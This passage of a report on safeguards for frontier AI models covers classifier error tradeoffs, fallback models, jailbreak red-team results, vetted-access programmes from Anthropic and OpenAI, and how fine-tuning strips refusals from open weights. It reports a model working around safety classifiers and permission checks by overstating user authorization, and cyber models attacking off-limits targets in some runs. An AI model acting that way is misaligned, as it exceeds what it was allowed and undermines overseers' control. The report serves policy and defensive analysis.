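| Lenient (catches 80%, wrongly blocks 0.1%) | 80 | 20 | about 1,000 | 7.4% |
| Middle (catches 95%, wrongly blocks 1%) | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Strict (catches 99%, wrongly blocks 5%) | 99 | 1 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

Going from the lenient setting to the middle one stops 15 more harmful requests, but blocks about 600 more harmless ones for each. Going from middle to strict stops only four more, and blocks about 10,000 more harmless ones for each. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm a single missed request could do. It would be absurd for requests about picking locks, but might be well justified for requests for help with a dangerous virus.

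A provider can also block fewer harmless requests without changing the threshold by screening in two stages. Suppose a first stage like Fable's probe passes on only 20,000 requests, including all 100 harmful ones. A second stage with the same error rates would still stop 95 harmful requests but would wrongly block only 199. In practice the second stage would do worse, because the harmless requests that reach it would include questions about hacking, which are harder to tell from harmful requests than recipes are.

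The five misses matter more than they seem to, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, 14 attempts would give a better than even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, though, and a blocked one leaves a record, so someone with a dozen blocked requests in an afternoon is much easier to notice than someone who succeeds the first time.

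### Fallback to a weaker model

At launch, when a classifier stopped a request like the engineer's, Anthropic sent it to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, instead of returning an error message, and told the user it had done so. This makes a false positive much less disruptive, because a programmer whose harmless question triggers the filter still gets an answer from a strong model, though not the one she chose.

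Fallback to Opus 4.8 limits what an attacker gains from Fable but does not guarantee a refusal. Opus 4.8 may still help within its own safeguards. In Anthropic's June comparison, it was among the models that could demonstrate the flaw. Anthropic accepts this because it aims to withhold the extra ability that Fable has over other available models.

In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5 per cent of Fable 5 sessions included a fallback. The share of requests that triggered one was probably lower still, because a session can contain many requests. But the 5 per cent figure covers all users, most of whom never ask about exploits or proteins. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, a report on outside testers' difficulties, gives fallback rates by benchmark. The rate on ProgramBench was 100 per cent, so people whose work resembles that benchmark were in effect using Opus 4.8.

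The same report found that even professional testers could not readily tell which of the two models they were getting, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise to notify users. Anthropic had first planned to weaken Fable's answers on AI development without telling anyone. It dropped the secrecy after protests, as Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026).

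### Retuning the biology classifier

Anthropic set the widest safety margin for biology. At launch, it blocked almost every biology question on Fable 5, whereas its earlier models had blocked only a narrow set about weapons. When a reporter for Understanding AI asked "What is protein?" the day after the release, the system switched to a weaker model. By the time the article appeared, Fable answered the question normally.

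Anthropic said it went this far because it worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with risky research that looks ordinary, and because its models had become better at real laboratory problems. In one test, models of Fable's class outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. They had no special training for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

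Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the correction of 7 August. The company rewrote the classifier's constitution to define harmless uses in detail, got feedback from internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new data generated from the revised rules. It then checked that the classifier still generally flagged harmful material and dual-use research. In Anthropic's testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent.

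Most of the gain went to everyday users. People could now ask Fable 5 to explain lab results or symptoms, students could ask about biology, and health workers got more help with clinical tasks. Anthropic still sent requests it considers dual use, including virology, toxicology and molecular design, to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. It admitted that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

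It is hard to allow more requests in those fields because harmless and harmful work can be the same. Researchers who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated components of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. A classifier can't determine from one request why someone wants a toxin. Better rules can distinguish a patient's question from a laboratory's, but not a laboratory with a harmless purpose from one with a harmful purpose.

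The significance of the 85 per cent cut also depends on its starting point. A filter that blocks nearly everything makes many mistakes that are easy to remove, so the cut is better evidence that the launch version was crude than that the new one is precise. It does not measure how many harmful requests the new version lets through.

### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

With Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, Anthropic began allowing anyone to ask Fable to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write. The classifiers still block such searches in compiled binaries, the form in which companies usually ship programs. Anthropic reasons that defenders normally have the source code of their own software, while attackers often don't. The engineer can therefore have Fable inspect her company's site for new flaws. But a hospital technician can't have it check a program the hospital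 bought if the vendor keeps the source code, because the hospital has only the binary.

Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking than its predecessor. But according to its system card, it blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5. A classifier can keep a wide margin and still block less defensive work if it gets better at telling defensive requests from harmful ones.

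Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55 per cent fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing across Anthropic's app and its coding and office tools. Cyber blocks fell by about 60 per cent and biology blocks by about 40 per cent. Multiplying the August and November biology figures would mean that Fable 5.2 blocks about a tenth as many biology requests as Fable 5 did at launch, but this estimate is doubtful because Anthropic measured the two figures separately.

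Fable 5.2's classifiers still block the engineer's request, along with other exploit generation and penetration testing, and Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifiers also still block most biology research, which goes to Opus 5. Five months of retuning removed many accidental blocks but left most of the deliberate ones in place.

The distillation safeguards, by contrast, became stricter. Anthropic had previously reported that the techniques now in Fable 5.2 cut the data that distillers could collect by 90 to 99 per cent.

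### Stored logs and closed accounts

A classifier has to judge quickly, mostly from the current request. Some attacks become visible only when someone compares many requests or recognises a jailbreak weeks after it worked. This is why Anthropic introduced the 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It promised not to train models on the data, to log every time a person looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Reviewers also use the retained data to find false positives.

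Later review can catch things that a filter on a single request would miss. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use, for example, it found that Mythos 5.1 had worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the monitored outputs, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task. But review comes after the response, so if the engineer had been a criminal and the filter had missed her request, she would already have the exploit. Each provider's logs also cover only its own models and, in most cases, only the past month.

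Business customers complained about the rule. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned them that it overrode earlier zero-retention agreements. In August, Anthropic was reported to be planning to let large customers hold the required logs in their own cloud storage. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) objected that this changes only where the copy is kept, and a law firm or hospital may need no copy to exist.

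The resulting system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, runs automated monitoring on prompts and answers in the customer's own infrastructure. Anthropic treats this as compatible with zero data retention because Anthropic itself stores nothing. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe are among the companies trying it in a private beta. Eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with zero retention until they adopt the new system, and everyone else is subject to 30-day retention. The compromise keeps the automatic check but probably makes human investigation harder, because Anthropic's analysts would need the customer's help to review old requests after someone discovers a new jailbreak.

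The last layer is closing the account, which stops a known abuser unless that person returns under another name. The invented example shows why Anthropic doesn't treat a blocked request by itself as a violation. A provider that closed an account after every block would expel about 105 innocent users for each guilty one. Before closing an account, the provider needs to see a pattern or have a person read the conversation.

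### How long the safeguards hold

Testers mainly look for universal jailbreaks, which let a user treat the model as if it had no safeguards. Narrower jailbreaks unlock a single behaviour and do less damage. Most of what is known about the strength of Fable's safeguards comes from Anthropic's own publications, even where outsiders did the testing.

Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for weaknesses, and they found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. One outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its single harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits or evading defences, even when the requests used any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

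The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, got further, making progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial testing window, according to Anthropic, though it had not completed one. This is the most worrying of the results because it came from skilled people who had little time. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the June change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed they were "extraordinarily strong", which is a qualitative judgement.

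Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for published flaws, using more than 6,500 requests. It obtained no complete exploit from Fable alone and found no universal jailbreak. Of the 11 possible breaks it reported, one was permitted work, six led to no working exploit, and four led to working exploits with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as well without Fable's help, which would make these breaks unimportant, but this is not a measured result.

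Another firm, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information from Fable 5.1 on two of 200 harmful or dual-use questions, and both were dual-use. On 24 pieces of code with known flaws, it got the model to identify the flaws, which the rules allow, but never to write a working exploit. In Anthropic's own test, an automated attacker could call the model up to 400 times per task, and Fable 5.1 resisted it about as well as Fable 5 did.

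Seventy-four hours is about two working weeks for one person. A criminal group with money at stake, or an intelligence service, can spend far longer, so these tests can only show that a jailbreak is not quick. The system card calls jailbreaking Fable 5.1 "extremely difficult, though not impossible". Anthropic says it aims to make the remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

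Fable 5.2 blocks less than half as often as Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. The UK institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the underlying model before release, but tests of a model's abilities don't measure the strength of the filters around it.

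## Verifying users and granting them more

The engineer's exploit request looks the same as an attacker's. To help the engineer and refuse the attacker, the provider has to learn things it can't confirm from the request alone, such as who is asking, where they work and whether the site's owner agreed to the test.

Under trusted access, the provider handles these questions through an application process. It checks a person or company in advance, then loosens the safeguards on the account or gives it a stronger model. Verifying someone's identity doesn't prove good intentions, but a verified user has given a real name, and often an employer's, so she has more to lose than an anonymous customer if the provider traces an attack to her account.

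### Promote, manage or deny

Developers can also try to put defenders ahead of attackers, a strategy known as differential access. Under this strategy, they consider which defenders could safely use a model's hacking skills, as well as how criminals might misuse them. Developers can promote access, manage it or deny it by default.

Promoting access suits models with modest capabilities. The developer publishes the weights or opens the model to everyone, and may also train defenders or pay for their use of the model. Defenders everywhere can then experiment, but so can criminals, and nobody oversees either group.

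Managed access suits riskier models. The developer sorts users into tiers. A large software company might get nearly all of the model's capabilities, an independent researcher might get help proving that a software flaw is real, and the general public might get neither. This takes a lot of administration and favours organisations with the staff to fill in forms.

Denying access by default suits a model that could let a small gang work at the level of a national intelligence agency. Only a few chosen defenders can use it, perhaps under supervision. This prevents the most misuse, but it leaves everyone else unprepared if an attacker steals the model or builds a similar one.

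Who gets access depends largely on the model's strongest skill, because an attacker can use that skill even if the model is weak in other areas. It also depends on how much damage an attack on a given defender would cause, and on whether that defender could use the access well and keep it from being stolen. These considerations often conflict. A rural water utility matters a great deal to its customers but may have no security staff, so a login to a powerful hacking model would do it little good and might help someone who stole it. Developers can still help such organizations by giving access to the companies that supply their software or guard their networks.

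### Project Glasswing's growing circle

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model so that they could look for flaws in their own code. This was close to denying access by default. In June it announced about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements before getting access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that it chose partners for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The June group added organisations in power, water, healthcare and communications. Many of its members were vendors whose code other organisations rely on, so their fixes also protect customers who never had to pass a check.

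Anthropic staged the release to give partners time to find and fix flaws before other companies had models of the same class. It expected that to happen within 6 to 12 months, and thought those companies might release their models without safeguards. The plan works only if flaws are fixed as fast as they are found, and Anthropic called checking, reporting and patching the bottleneck.

Anthropic could not hand-pick partners for long. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced tools, so its 200 partners were at most about one in 1,000 of them. It also wrote on 2 June that, to its knowledge, no AI developer yet had safeguards strong and precise enough for general release. The release of Fable 5 a week later, with an unusually wide safety margin, fits that statement because the filters were strong but far from precise.

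In August Anthropic began giving more customers the results of Mythos 5's work without letting them talk to the model. It reasoned that the risk is greatest when a malicious user can steer a model directly. Companies on its Enterprise plan can use a product called Claude Security to have Mythos 5 scan code they own. They get a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix, and a person must approve every repair. Security companies are building Mythos into their own tools in a similar way. A list of flaws would still help a thief who had copied someone else's code, so the rule about owning the code matters as much as the restricted interface.

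In the next stage, in October, Anthropic added Mythos to its Cyber Verification Program, so defenders could apply to use the model directly without an invitation.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

The programme used to offer one level of looser safeguards on some Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic now divides it into three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
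|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorized penetration testing (simulated attacks), exploit development | Authorized testing of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit; an individual's access covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
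| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

All three tiers include the same models, the newest of which is Mythos 5.2, but differ in what the safeguards allow. Anthropic forbids some things in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock a service offline. Approval loosens only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a vetted penetration tester who asks about virology is still subject to the ordinary biology filter.

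An owner or administrator applies once for the whole organisation and gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Defense Access, the applicant describes the team's security work and attests that the organisation has certain protections.

Red Team Access also requires evidence. A bank might apply for its in-house red team, which attacks the bank's own systems and reports what it finds. The bank can submit an audited security certificate to show that it takes security seriously, and professional qualifications, published research or a redacted test report to show that the testers are competent. It must also name the team's lead and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers links it can check independently, such as one to a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. An applicant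 who qualifies only for a lower tier gets that tier while the review continues, and a rejected applicant can reapply after seven days.

The protections mostly guard against stolen logins. A customer's software usually identifies itself to the provider with an API key, a long password that it sends with each request. Anyone who copies the key can use the account until the key expires or someone cancels it. Defense Access currently requires multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at sign-in) and new API keys at least every seven days.

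From 15 December 2026 it will ban static and long-lived keys. Software will instead have to get short-lived credentials through a system that confirms its identity. People will need phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, such as a hardware key that won't work on a fake sign-in page. Applicants for Red Team Access already need phishing-resistant sign-in, along with background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections.

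After approval, an administrator on the Enterprise plan or the API must still assign the programme to a role or a workspace. On the smaller Team plan, it applies automatically to every user. For the two higher tiers on the API, every administrator counts towards the limit of 75 or 25, and if an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

Members must also let Anthropic retain their data so its staff can investigate signs of misuse. Organisations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can join with zero data retention, but only for internal work.

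### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI split its trusted-access programme into two tiers in August 2026. It recommends Daybreak Blue to most security teams, for tasks such as malware analysis, code review and checking repairs. The other tier, Red, covers penetration testing and exploit development. OpenAI lists proof-of-concept exploits under Red, although the engineer would normally rerun one to check a repair. Blue should therefore help her more at the end of her job than at the beginning.

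| Model | Ordinary customer | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Available to every Red organisation |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Separate approval needed |

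Blue currently makes no difference on OpenAI's newest general models, though OpenAI says it is working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had delayed Astra because the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, which probably explains the company's caution.

An individual who wants Blue must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. She must turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and sign-in codes sent by email or text message. She must also register two secure sign-in methods, at least one of which is a physical key built to the FIDO2 standard. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count, because the private half of the credential must never leave the device. She then proves her identity and sets up the hardware key for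 Daybreak. OpenAI may still reject her after she completes these steps.

The security makes accounts harder to recover. OpenAI warns that a member who loses every sign-in method and the recovery keys may never get the account back. Even with a recovery key, she has to wait 48 hours.

Approved members then have to switch Daybreak on. In a company, the workspace owner enables it for chosen roles, or the owner of the API account enables it for particular projects. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user must also turn on a Daybreak switch, which is off by default. This is a sensible precaution because the looser safeguards apply only where someone has asked for them, so an employee of a vetted company who is writing ordinary software keeps the standard ones.

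### Why removing the filter barely changed the result

In OpenAI's test of advanced security requests, removing the outer filter under Blue raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate only from 1.5 to 2.0 per cent. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent of the requests under Red. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialised model, completed 57.3 per cent.

If the test had 200 requests, the model under Blue would complete four without the filter and refuse or fail the other 196. With the filter on, it would complete three, a difference small enough to be chance. Most of the protection came from the model's own training, which OpenAI cannot switch off for one account, so the company trained a separate model for Red.

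One of the prompts OpenAI published asks for a tool that gets around the password store on a Mac and decrypts the browser's cookies, the small files that keep people signed in to websites. GPT-5.6 Sol refused with and without the filter, and GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused, but GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. Such a tool could help a tester show a client how far an intruder might get, or help a thief take over accounts. With a completion rate of 95 per cent, the model's own refusals provide hardly any protection, so OpenAI depends on choosing and monitoring its customers.

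The test is weak evidence of Blue's value for routine work, because OpenAI chose requests from the offensive end of security work. In OpenAI's earlier React example, a vetted customer of GPT-5.5 got a working exploit that an ordinary customer could not get. For a hospital that mostly investigates alerts, Blue may remove nearly all the blocks.

### GPT-6 Cyber, a gate within Red

On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released a more capable model, a version of GPT-6 Astra, to selected Red customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as finding and validating exploitable flaws while staying within the scope researchers set. OpenAI rates the model's hacking ability "Critical", one level above GPT-5.6-Cyber's, and plans to extend access to all Red customers.

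Until then, a Red organisation needs separate approval for it. By default, API requests must come from networks that OpenAI has approved, so a copied key is not enough on its own to gain access. Customers with zero data retention must also set up Private Safety Processing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) explains that the system looks for suspicious patterns across a customer's related requests and sends OpenAI a limited warning, without showing OpenAI's staff the content.

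ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 per cent of the tasks in a test called RemoteExploitBench, while GPT-6 Astra under Blue refused them all. GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, which implies that there were about 20. Astra keeps its standard safeguards under Blue, so this comparison, unlike the GPT-5.6 test, cannot separate the filter's effect from that of the trained refusals.

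The more a model is willing to do, the more it matters that it attacks only what the user has permission to test. Otherwise, an honest tester could break into a stranger's server by accident. To test this, OpenAI gave its models a target to exploit, with an off-limits service nearby. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that, without special safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber went out of bounds in 5.51 per cent of runs (about one in 18) and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07 per cent (about one in 1,400). That is a large improvement, but the test covered only one way a model might go out of bounds, and a real network has many.

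### Three applicants

Suppose the vendor of a hospital's record system announces a flaw, and the hospital's security analyst wants to know whether her installation is vulnerable. This is routine defensive work, so she needs only the lower tier of either programme. With Anthropic, the hospital applies for Defense Access and should hear back in about two days. If it has the Team plan, everyone in its Claude organisation, including the finance office, gets the looser safeguards. On the Enterprise plan, an administrator can limit them to the security staff.

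Data retention will probably cause her more trouble than the vetting. Her requests may include details of the hospital's network or even patient records, and Anthropic stores members' requests unless the hospital has an exemption. If the hospital uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, it can't join without that exemption. OpenAI handles zero data retention separately from Daybreak, so the hospital should settle both before she starts.

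Cost may be less of a problem. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for essential services. The hospital also doesn't need Red to get a penetration test. It can hire a testing firm, and in that case Anthropic wants the firm to apply.

Anthropic can approve a freelancer who lives on bug bounties for Defense Access on a paid personal plan. It asks her for a physical identity document and possibly a selfie. It counts independent bounty research as internal use, so she needs no further permission. She can get help confirming that a flaw is real, but full exploit development requires Red Team Access, which is closed to individuals. That may cost her money, since many bounty programmes pay more for a demonstrated attack. If a company hires her to test its systems, the work becomes external use, and Anthropic asks for a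 company officer's signature on the application for that.

With OpenAI's Blue tier, GPT-6 Sol would refuse her less often, but only in Codex or ChatGPT. According to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026), individuals lost Blue access through the API on 20 November. Their keys still work, but the usual refusals are back, so any tool she had built on the API is much less useful. She would need a business account to regain Blue there.

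A bug hunter also has to think about what happens to her findings, because her sessions can contain unfixed flaws that she may have promised to keep secret. *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that OpenAI would train its models on Blue sessions from personal accounts starting on 29 November, even if the member had turned training off. OpenAI said this was to improve safeguards against cyber misuse. Members had particular reason to be annoyed, because the security setting that OpenAI requires for Blue turns training off automatically. OpenAI offered an opt-out after members complained, and a bug hunter should use it before she pastes in anything confidential.

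A security testing firm with four employees needs Red Team Access because its core work is attacking systems with permission. Anthropic accepts any one of several proofs in the firm's own name, such as a recognised testing accreditation or recent credit for finding a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Without one, the firm must have been registered for at least a year, describe its services publicly, employ at least two testers with offensive security qualifications, and supply a recent client reference, contract or redacted report. A new firm with one qualified tester would fail the registration and staffing requirements, however skilled the tester. Publishing a flaw under the firm's name may be its fastest way to qualify.

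A business that works for clients needs more than approval for internal use. It must then register its testing as a managed service, in which its own staff operate Claude and the client sees only finished, reviewed work. Anthropic aims to respond to the registration within about a week. Even if both reviews run on time, the firm will wait about three weeks before it can use the model for a client, and it could be removed from the programme for starting early.

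With OpenAI, the firm would apply for Red, whose rules are less clear on this point. Members may test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, as in a penetration test. But OpenAI also limits Daybreak to internal use and bars members from extending it to customers or customer-facing work. It refers firms with customer-facing services to a partner programme. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported in June that this programme lets security vendors use OpenAI's models in the products and services they sell. The firm should get OpenAI's answer in writing before it bids for a contract.

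### Stolen logins, insiders and stray refusals

Vetting makes an account more attractive to thieves, who get its looser safeguards without passing any check. Hardware keys protect well against fake sign-in pages but do much less if malware is running on the member's computer, because the thief can then use a session the member has opened. Using short-lived credentials and limiting access to approved networks reduce what a thief can do with copied credentials.

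An insider already has a valid login, a genuine job and permission to test something. Anthropic tries to limit this risk with background checks and by capping the number of users in the higher tiers. But it asks organisations to attest to their controls, which is much weaker than inspecting them, so a careless firm can promise more than it does. Anthropic and OpenAI also rely on monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), OpenAI watches for actions outside the user's authorization. This should catch an employee who attacks an obviously unrelated company more easily than one who strays into a neighbouring system of the same client.

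The provider's own checks can fail too. OpenAI admitted to a technical error in verifying individual Blue members, removed access from the affected accounts and apologised. It told those members to apply again, with no guarantee that they would get their access back.

Approved members still have some requests refused. Axios reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered only to vetted customers, still failed to complete more than four in ten of the advanced test requests. Anthropic warns members that permitted work may be refused or blocked while it refines its safeguards.

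When this happens, it is hard to identify the cause. A Daybreak member may have left the switch off, chosen a model that Blue doesn't affect, or used the wrong project, or the cause may be the model's own training. OpenAI advises members to check all of this and then contact support. A tester who has a client's permission to attack its systems for one weekend may run out of time before the problem is resolved.

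### Companies that choose the defenders

These programmes let a few AI companies decide which defenders get the strongest tools. A bank in Glasswing could search its code with Mythos months before a smaller bank could apply, and criminals could attack the smaller bank in the meantime. The entry rules also favour registered businesses that already have certificates and qualified staff. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

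Some researchers argue that Blue's limits leave them at a disadvantage against criminals who use open-weight models without guardrails, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. This is only partly right, because defenders can run the same open-weight models, though a hospital may be much less willing than a criminal gang to run a model stripped of its safeguards. Blue's limits do deny defenders the lead that a stronger hosted model would provide.

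The companies can fairly answer that they have to choose who gets access. If they opened GPT-6 Cyber to everyone, criminals would get it on the same day as water utilities and would probably learn to use it sooner. If they gave it to nobody, defenders would lose their head start. The programmes have also grown quickly. OpenAI says Daybreak includes thousands of security professionals, and within six months Anthropic went from inviting 50 partners to accepting applications.

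Defenders who lack expertise are better served by getting the results of a model's work. A small clinic needs a repair from its software supplier rather than an exploit, and the supplier can use Mythos to write that repair. Money also helps, and Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for groups that secure open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. The bug hunter gains much less from this approach, since her job is to find and prove the flaws herself.

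Involving governments would reassure some people more than others. Anthropic works with the US government to expand Glasswing and review Specialized Access, so a defender in Brazil or India has little say. OpenAI has partnerships with several other governments and with EU institutions, but it still decides who gets into Daybreak.

A rejected defender can reapply, but in both programmes the company that refused her also judges the new application. An outside body could hear appeals without taking over the whole process. Anthropic already accepts accreditation from independent organisations as proof that a testing firm is genuine, so it could also ask such organisations to review its refusals.

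## Deciding whether to release the weights

Vetting users works only while the provider runs the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, a bank's security testers and the criminals they worry about can download the same file without applying for access. A developer can publish a hosted model's weights at any time, but it can't withdraw weights it has already published. So before a release, it has to work out which safeguards it will lose and whether the remaining limits are enough.

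### What the developer gives up

Most of the safeguards on a hosted model like Fable 5 sit outside the weights, so the developer can't enforce them once it releases the weights. It can publish a safety classifier along with the model, but anyone who runs the model can leave the classifier out. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) still recommends publishing one, because it prevents some accidental misuse and gives other companies something to build on. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.ai, which publishes its own GLM models and so has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

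The developer also loses its logs, so it can't see a pattern of abuse or trace an attack to a customer.

Updates become voluntary once the weights are released. When Anthropic learned of a jailbreak in June, it added a classifier that applied to every Fable 5 user. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but an attacker will keep the old one. The Hugging Face model card for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 showed about 410,000 downloads in one month, and Z.ai can't recall any of those copies.

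Few of the people who download a model can alter it, but this offers limited protection. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who run a model unchanged, from skilled developers, professional teams and organisations with resources like the developer's own. A professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The developer therefore has to plan for the most capable group that might share an altered version, even if that group is tiny.

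### Memory, money and skill

The largest open models are hard to run. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run* (Dugan, 2026) explains that the memory needed for the weights can be estimated by multiplying the number of parameters by the bits used to store each one, then dividing by eight to get bytes. K3 uses four bits per parameter, so its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, and working memory for a single user brings the total to about 1.5 terabytes. The largest consumer graphics cards have 32 gigabytes of memory.

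K3 uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for each token it produces. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need a different set, so the whole model has to stay loaded.

| Way of using Kimi K3 | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Hosted by Moonshot or another company | $3 per million tokens of input, $15 per million of output |
| Eight rented AMD chips of a recent type | $38 an hour, or $27,800 a month |
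| Sixteen rented Nvidia H200 chips | $35,000 to $50,000 a month |
| Two purchased servers with eight H200s each | $740,000, before power and staff |
| A compressed copy on eight rented H200s | $25,000 a month, with worse results on long reasoning |

The hosted and AMD prices come from Dugan, who works for the cloud company DigitalOcean, and the others come from Featherless, which hosts open models. Both companies sell hosted access, so they benefit if readers choose it. But the arithmetic is easy to check, and Northflank, another cloud company, reports that Moonshot itself recommends 64 or more chips for serving K3 to many users.

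GLM-5.3 is smaller, with 753 billion parameters. At eight bits each, they take up about 750 gigabytes, which fits on one server with eight H200s. The server costs $320,000 to $420,000 to buy, or about $25,000 a month to rent at the median price. In early 2025 the chips for the largest Llama model cost about $200,000, so the best open models have become more expensive to run as they have improved.

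These costs hardly limit someone who is willing to use a copy hosted by another company. Dugan estimates that a heavy user of K3, producing 50 million tokens a month, would pay at most $750 for hosted access, about a fortieth of the price of renting the machines. The engineer with the flawed website would have no good reason to rent eight chips for one proof of concept.

Modifying K3 takes more hardware than running it. Its four-bit format is meant only for running the model. Further training needs greater precision, and at 16 bits the weights alone take up 5.6 terabytes. Tse and colleagues conclude that, at the frontier, the risk of deliberate modification is concentrated among well-resourced groups. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, although highly motivated attackers remain a concern. For smaller models, neither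 money nor skill is much of a barrier.

### Why trained refusals do not last

In pretraining, a language model learns language, facts and skills from a very large amount of text. In post-training, which is much shorter, it learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Post-training mostly changes which abilities the model uses, so a model that refuses a request usually still has the knowledge needed to answer it. Someone who holds the weights can make that knowledge available again by training the model further.

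According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), tampering with an open model's safeguards may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even if the model was built to resist thousands of steps of further training (each step is a small adjustment of the weights). Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident, as it can on hosted models, so a hospital that adapts an open model to its own paperwork should test the model's refusals again afterwards.

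In 2023 researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, for less than $0.20. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that because hosted models have this weakness too, a rule against publishing weights would not solve the real problem. This is partly right, because a provider that sells fine-tuning does take on this risk. But the provider can inspect the training data, test the altered model, filter its answers and close the account, while the publisher of a downloadable model can do none of this.

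Some open models refuse few requests as released. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, assessed GLM-5.2 in July and found that its safeguards allow it to help develop exploits. The engineer could probably get her proof of concept from it without modifying the model.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer that can't reliably hide an ability in a model can try not to teach the model that ability. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public test of this idea. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and removed dual-use biology text from the training data for some of them.

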